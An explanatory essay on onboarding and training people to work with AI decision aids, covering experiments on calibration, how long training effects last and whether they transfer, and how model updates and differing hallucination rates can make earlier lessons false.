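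Practice did not noticeably improve accuracy in the test. This is unsurprising, because people were nearly guessing on hard images, with 53% accuracy, while the algorithm was 70% accurate. Using its answer on an extra 10% of these images would raise accuracy on them by only about 0.10 × (70 − 53) = 1.7 percentage points. As in the 2021 experiment, people who knew a good rule often did not follow it. Students who had read the best strategy used the algorithm on little more than half of the hard images, and some participants said they wanted to compete with it.

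Liang and colleagues call their intervention training, but it taught students about their own ability rather than about the algorithm. It resembles the practice a control group would get in a study of onboarding. If practice alone can lead people to use an AI on the right cases, researchers who don't include a practice-only control may wrongly credit their lessons with that effect. However, the experiment can't show that the hard images themselves were responsible, because the students who saw them also did twice as many practice trials.

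### How much an early lead is worth

Suppose trained users are right on 80% of cases from the start, while untrained users start at 70%. If the untrained users get feedback, they improve steadily and catch up after 100 cases; otherwise they stay at 70%.

| Cases each user handles | Extra right decisions from training, if untrained users get feedback | Extra right decisions from training, if they don't |
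|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 100 | 5 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 100 |

If the gap closes at a steady rate, the total benefit is

starting lead × number of cases needed to catch up ÷ 2.

Here that is 0.10 × 100 ÷ 2 = 5 decisions. Training raises accuracy by nine percentage points for a user who handles only 20 cases, but by half a point for one who handles 1,000 with feedback. A study that tested people on 20 cases would find the same large benefit for both.

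Five decisions may still matter, depending on the task. Wrong guesses about hotel reviews are unimportant, but a long course could be justified if it kept every radiologist in a large hospital from misreading five scans.

Learning through use takes longer when the AI is more accurate, because users see fewer of its mistakes. If a user must see ten mistakes to recognise a pattern, she will need about 50 cases with an AI that is wrong 20% of the time, but about 1,000 with one that is wrong 1% of the time. In both cases, training could save her from accepting at most those ten mistakes, so its value depends mainly on how much harm each mistake does.

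Sometimes a single mistake is enough, as it was for the students in the spacecraft experiment who had received only a warning. Lessons that experience can easily replace may fade fastest. For example, an overall accuracy figure has much less influence once users have seen the AI's score for themselves.

### An experiment that could settle the question

A better experiment would cross training with feedback during use. Researchers would randomly assign people to four groups:

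| | Correct answers shown during use | No correct answers during use |
|---|---|---|
| **Lessons about the AI** | Group 1 | Group 2 |
| **Practice only** | Group 3 | Group 4 |

Before the test, all four groups would spend the same time on the same practice cases, with the same feedback on their answers. Only groups 1 and 2 would get lessons about the AI. Everyone would then handle perhaps 200 cases with the AI's help, and for each block of 20 the researchers would measure team accuracy and how well people anticipated the AI's errors.

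If group 3 caught up with group 1, training would only have given people a head start, and the researchers could measure its value by adding up the gap in each block. If group 3 caught up but group 2 stayed ahead of group 4, training would be useful mainly where people get no feedback. If group 1 stayed ahead of group 3 to the end, people would have learned something from the lessons that they had not learned from experience. Group 3 might also overtake group 1, perhaps because a lesson was too simple and discouraged people from looking for exceptions. A fifth group could start work immediately, to show whether the time spent on practice was worthwhile.

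The experiment would have to be large. If people's scores on a block of 20 cases have a standard deviation of 12 percentage points, researchers would need about 90 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point lead. To have the same chance of detecting a lead five points larger without feedback than with it, they would need about 180 people in each of the four groups.

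Liang and colleagues came close to this design by crossing practice with feedback across 480 images. But the feedback only summarized each block, and the algorithm's errors were random, so there was no failure pattern to teach. Jones and colleagues varied feedback on individual answers but did not include any training.

### Learning to disagree like experienced workers

Calibration training needs cases with known correct answers, which some jobs don't provide. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who screen calls to a child maltreatment hotline decide which reports to investigate. Since 2016 they have used an AI that estimates risk to the child. According to *Towards a Learner-Centered Explainable AI* (2022), the workers focus on immediate safety, while the AI predicts indirect signs of risk over a much longer period. A worker and the AI can therefore disagree even when both are right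 about what they are assessing.

In *Training Towards Critical Use*, Kawakami, Guerdan and colleagues (2023) proposed that training in such jobs should instead aim for "critical use", in which people weigh the AI's prediction against knowledge they have and the AI lacks. In a randomised online experiment, they gave novices quick, low-stakes practice at screening reports with an AI. The novices came to disagree with the AI in ways similar to experienced workers. Their explanations showed that they used the written case stories, which the AI had not seen, to decide when to rely on it.

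This training is a form of learning through use, but it takes little time and puts no child at risk. The result suggests that novices can acquire some of the habits of experienced workers without spending years on the job. But it shows an improvement in their decisions only if experienced workers have good reasons for disagreeing with the AI.

*Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) notes that it is important for call workers to be free to depart from the algorithm when it makes errors. Workers may also hear details in a call that are missing from the county's databases.

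However, *Towards a Learner-Centered Explainable AI* reports that the county's workers had little or no opportunity to learn about the AI and were unsure how to combine its predictions with their own judgement. They had more experience with families and referrals than with the AI's errors. Some of their disagreements with the AI may also come from shared prejudices or pressure from managers, and novices who learned to make decisions like them could pick these up.

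Suppose experienced workers overrule the AI on 30 of 100 reports, and a later review shows which reports needed investigation. If the workers were right on 20 of the 30, a novice who made the same choices would get ten more reports right than by always following the AI. If they were right on only 12, she would get six fewer right. A novice could also overrule the AI just as often but on different reports, so a similar rate of disagreement would not show that she had learned what the workers know.

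Hotline records can't easily show whether experienced workers make good decisions. *Leveraging Expert Consistency* points out that the types of calls vary by day and time, so workers on different shifts see different cases. Researchers could instead give novices and experienced workers the same past reports, ask for their reasons, and compare their decisions with what later happened to the children. Reports that nobody investigated would still be a problem, because harm to those children may never have been discovered.

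## How long the effects last and whether they carry over

A radiologist who takes a tutorial in January may still be using the AI in June, perhaps on different kinds of scan. Retention is how much of the training's effect remains after a delay. Transfer is whether the training helps with kinds of cases, tasks or AI models that it did not cover.

A lesson can stop working in three ways. The user may forget it. She may remember it but give more weight to her own experience, just as people gave less weight to the AI's stated accuracy once they had seen its score. Or the developer may change the AI so that the lesson is no longer true. A reminder helps a user who has forgotten, but it does harm if the AI has changed or if her experience has become a better guide than the lesson.

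To measure retention, researchers need to compare taught users with a control group twice:

retention = taught users' lead at the later test ÷ their lead just after training.

Suppose taught users are right on 80% of cases just after training and untaught users on 70%. Two months later, the figures are 78% and 74%. The taught users' accuracy has dropped by only two points, but their lead has fallen from ten points to four, so they have retained 40% of it. Part of that fall comes from the untaught users, who have learned through use. To measure forgetting alone, researchers would have to keep some people in both groups away from the AI between the tests.

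### Delays in the published studies

Most of the main experiments on onboarding tested people in the same session as the training.

| Study | Training | Delay before the test |
|---|---|---|
| Mozannar and colleagues, 2021 | Selected examples | None |
| Mozannar and colleagues, 2023 | Rules about regions | None |
| Stringham and colleagues | The same rules, for GPT-3.5 | None |
| *To Err Is AI!* | Debugging exercises | None |
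| Puppart and Aru | Short text on ChatGPT | None |
| Clerc and colleagues | Two-hour workshop | Two days |
| Simulated plant, 45 people | Practice with an aid that failed | One week |

In the 2021 experiment, Mozannar and colleagues had users write rules partly to help them retain each lesson, but the rules stayed on the screen during the test, so users did not have to remember them.

The two delayed tests provide little evidence about retention. Clerc and colleagues did not test pupils straight after the workshop, so nobody knows how much of its effect had faded two days later. In the plant experiment, people did badly after a week on a kind of failure they had not practised, which looks more like poor transfer than forgetting.

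### Delayed tests with driver assistance

Longer studies exist for adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a set speed and a safe distance from the car ahead. The evidence is indirect because the system acts on its own instead of advising the driver. But drivers, like people who use decision aids, have to know when the system will fail.

Beggiato, Pereira and colleagues (2015), in *Learning and development of trust, acceptance and the mental model of ACC*, gave 15 drivers the owner's manual to read and then had them drive the same route ten times within two months. Learning, trust and acceptance followed a power law, with large gains at first and smaller ones in each later session. All three levelled off after the fifth drive, after 185 km and about three and a half hours of driving in total, and none declined afterwards.

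The drivers' knowledge of the system's limits was less stable. Limits that they had read about but never experienced on the road tended to drop out of their mental models. Beggiato and colleagues therefore recommend reminding drivers of these limits from time to time. The study was small and everyone read the manual, so it can't show how much the manual helped at first. It also can't separate forgetting from the effect of many trouble-free drives.

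If the same happens with AI decision aids, users will most quickly forget lessons about rare failures, which they are least likely to discover for themselves. Suppose a failure occurs at random about once every 500 km. Over ten drives of 37 km, or 370 km in total, the chance of not encountering it is e^(−370/500), or about 48%, so nearly half of the drivers would finish the two months without anything to remind them of the warning.

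Even experiencing a failure may not have a lasting effect. In *The more you know*, Kraus et al. (2019) found that a malfunction in a highly automated car lowered people's trust, but that trust recovered as they kept driving. Trust did not fall among people whose system was more transparent. This is good if the earlier level of trust was right. These drivers may also have stayed more watchful than their trust ratings suggest.

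In *Multimodal interface and reliability displays*, novices drove a partially automated car in three sessions a week apart. Displays showing the automation's limits improved specific parts of their mental models but had little effect on what they did in risky events. This is further evidence against the fourth premise in the argument for training, that corrected beliefs change decisions.

Researchers could study how long the effects of onboarding for AI decision aids last with a design from *Effects of preliminary information about adaptive cruise control*. Its 51 participants read one of three descriptions of the system. One covered every possible failure, one mentioned none, and one added failures that never happened. Everyone then drove the same 56 km of simulated motorway three times within six weeks. A similar study of an AI decision aid would show how quickly people stop expecting failures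 that never happen, and how quickly they learn from experience about failures the description left out.

### Evidence from other judgement training

Psychologists have run longer follow-ups of training in general judgement. In *Debiasing Decisions*, Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015) taught people about biases such as confirmation bias, the habit of seeking and interpreting evidence in ways that support one's existing beliefs. Participants either watched a 30-minute video or played a computer game for about an hour. The game also gave them practice and feedback on their own biases. They took a test before the training, another right after it and a third online, eight weeks later in the first experiment and 12 weeks later in the second.

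| Training | Fall in bias straight afterwards | Fall in bias at follow-up | Share of the fall that remained | Effect size at follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game, 8 weeks | 46% | 35% | 75% | 1.11 (0.89 to 1.33) |
| Video, 8 weeks | 19% | 20% | 108% | 0.66 (0.39 to 0.93) |
| Game, 12 weeks | 32% | 24% | 74% | 1.16 (0.93 to 1.39) |
| Video, 12 weeks | 26% | 19% | 75% | 1.07 (0.77 to 1.37) |

Effect sizes are in standard deviations, and the ranges are approximate 95% intervals calculated from the number of people at follow-up. In three of the four groups, about three-quarters of the improvement remained two or three months later.

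These figures probably overstate the effect of the training. There was no untrained group, so some of the improvement may have come from taking similar tests three times. About a fifth of the people who finished the laboratory session did not complete the follow-up, and they may have remembered less than those who did. The comparison between the game and the video is more reliable because the researchers randomly assigned people to one or the other. The game's advantage was still clear after eight weeks (p < 0.001) and borderline after 12 (p = 0.057), so at least the extra benefit of the game seems to have lasted two months.

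People's knowledge of the biases faded faster than their improvements in behaviour. Morewedge and colleagues also tested whether people could recognise the biases and tell them apart. At follow-up, people had kept only 37% to 54% of their gains on this test. The video had initially taught them more than the game, but the difference had disappeared by then.

This matters for onboarding because a lesson about one AI's failure pattern is closer to a fact than to a habit. People can practise considering the opposite of their first opinion on almost any decision, whereas "this model is weak on abstract algebra" applies only to some of one system's cases, and they can't work it out from anything else they know. Such a lesson may therefore fade more like the knowledge than like the behaviour, though no experiment has compared the two. But a radiologist who uses the same AI every day has many more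 chances to rehearse such a fact than the people in these experiments had to rehearse the definition of a bias.

The general training also carried over to problems it had not covered. The first game taught three of the six forms of confirmation bias in the test. Immediately afterwards, people had improved about equally on the taught forms (0.78 standard deviations) and the untaught forms (0.79). Eight weeks later, the improvement was 0.24 on the taught forms and 0.65 on the untaught ones. It is odd that the effect lasted better on the untaught forms, and without an untrained group it is hard to know how much of either improvement came from the game.

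A test in a business school gives better evidence of transfer. In *Debiasing Training Transfers to the Field*, students on three graduate programmes played the same game either before or after they solved a business case modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. They did not know that the case was part of a study. Among 290 students, those who had already played the game were 29% less likely to choose the inferior solution that confirmed the initial hypothesis (quoted in Bownds, 2019, *Training to reduce cognitive biases*). The training schedule determined who played first, so the order was not randomised.

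Forecasting tournaments are a closer parallel to calibration training, because forecasters have to judge how far to trust a probability. Mellers et al. (2014) found that training in probability improved calibration and resolution in forecasts of world events. Resolution means giving clearly different probabilities to events that happen and events that don't. A user deciding when to follow an AI needs a similar skill to tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

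Collins writes in *Better forecasting* that there is limited evidence that training can overcome biases, and cites Chang and colleagues' 2016 study of this training as a rare exception. The training took less than an hour a year, and the organisers repeated it in each of the four years. The tournaments therefore suggest that a short course can be worthwhile when people refresh it every year, but they do not show that the effects of a single lesson last four years. Forecasters also found out what had happened, whereas many users of AI decision aids never learn the correct answer.

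### Untaught topics and voluntary use

The 2021 experiment with selected examples allows a small test of transfer, because two of its 11 topics had no teaching example. Mozannar and colleagues reported users' scores separately for these two topics and the other nine.

| | Taught group, nine taught topics | Taught group, two other topics | Untaught group, same nine topics | Untaught group, same two topics |
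|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall F1 | 56.8 ± 3.6 | 70.9 ± 10.5 | 56.0 ± 3.6 | 72.9 ± 10.7 |
| F1 when deferring to the AI | 51.4 ± 4.9 | 43.0 ± 17.2 | 57.8 ± 5.2 | 56.7 ± 18.8 |
| F1 when answering themselves | 63.7 ± 5.2 | 96.1 ± 5.8 | 54.4 ± 5.1 | 85.0 ± 11.5 |
| Share of questions deferred | 56.1% ± 3.8 | 47.3% ± 11.6 | 49.4% ± 3.8 | 42.9% ± 11.8 |

Both the taught and untaught groups scored higher overall on the two topics the lessons didn't cover than on the topics they did, so the questions on those two topics were easier. When taught users deferred to the AI, they scored about eight points higher on the taught topics than on the other two, while the untaught group showed almost no such gap. This would be expected if the lessons helped only where they applied, but the eight-point difference has a margin of error of about 18 points either way. The margins imply that only about 70 of the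 taught group's 750 answers were on the two other topics.

A larger experiment of this kind would still not have found useful transfer, because the researchers had set the AI's strengths at random. Its failure on plants did not help users predict how well it would do on films. The best a user could do on a new topic was to recognise that her lessons did not cover it. People find this difficult, as the fall in scores on moral scenarios in Stringham and colleagues' study showed.

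Habits of using an AI may carry over more easily than facts about it. In *(Some) Benefits in Operator Decisions to Use AI After Experiencing Optimal Outcomes* (Patton, Clegg and colleagues, 2025), participants collected evidence about how ships were moving, with help from a machine-learning aid. At first, they had to gather a lot of evidence and use the aid heavily, so that they experienced good use. They then chose how much evidence to collect and when to turn the aid on.

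Once people had the choice, they collected less evidence and used the aid less often than the training had required. They still performed better than in trials without the aid. Patton and colleagues conclude that a short experience of good strategies can improve later decisions. But comparing performance with and without the aid doesn't separate the benefit of the training from the benefit of the aid. That would require giving some participants a free choice from the start. The drop in use shows more clearly that people who are required to use an aid well may not keep doing so once the requirement ends.

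### When the AI changes

Remembering a lesson that is no longer true can be worse than forgetting it, because forgetting only returns the user to her original accuracy. In the two-type example from the first section, following the AI only on type A raised the user's accuracy from 75% to 82.5%. If an update swaps the AI's accuracy on the two types (90% and 60%), the same rule lowers her accuracy to 67.5%, below the 75% she would get working alone.

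Current language models differ greatly in what they do when they don't know an answer. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, measures this with a set of factual questions. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines a model's hallucination rate as the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and refusals to guess. In autumn 2026 the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. The company's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

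Suppose that two models each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly, and count partial answers as refusals.

| Hallucination rate | Wrong answers | Refusals | Share of the answers given that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4%, as for Gemini 4 Argon | 2 | 38 | 97% |
| 59%, as for GPT-6.2 Astra | 24 | 16 | 72% |

A user could learn from the first model to accept its answer whenever it gave one. If she did the same with the second, she would accept 24 wrong answers. A user who had learned from the second model to look up every answer would waste a lot of time on the first, checking 62 answers to find about two errors. A user who learned only that language models sometimes invent facts would be right about both models, but still wouldn't know how much checking each one needs.

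Successive models from the same company can differ almost as much. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that the rate fell from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. A user could have learned that the older model almost never declined to answer when it lacked the answer, but this would no longer have been true after switching to the newer one. The 51% is not directly comparable with the 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, because Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy from the test between the two measurements.

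The rate also depends heavily on the test. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) reports that OpenAI's launch post first gave GPT-6 Astra a hallucination rate of 4.2% and soon changed it to 2%. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol went from 12.2% to 9.4%. The newer model does better on both companies' tests, but a tutorial that quoted 2% would give users a very different idea of how often it hallucinates than one that quoted 51%.

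Developers can easily check whether a model update has made a lesson false if they keep the held-out cases behind it. They can run the new model on those cases and compare its accuracy with the old model's. About 30 cases per region would usually be enough to detect a change as large as the example's, from 60% to 90%, but smaller changes would take many more. If a lesson no longer applies, developers need to tell the users who learned it. This check covers only regions that already have a lesson, so developers also have to search the new model's errors for new patterns.
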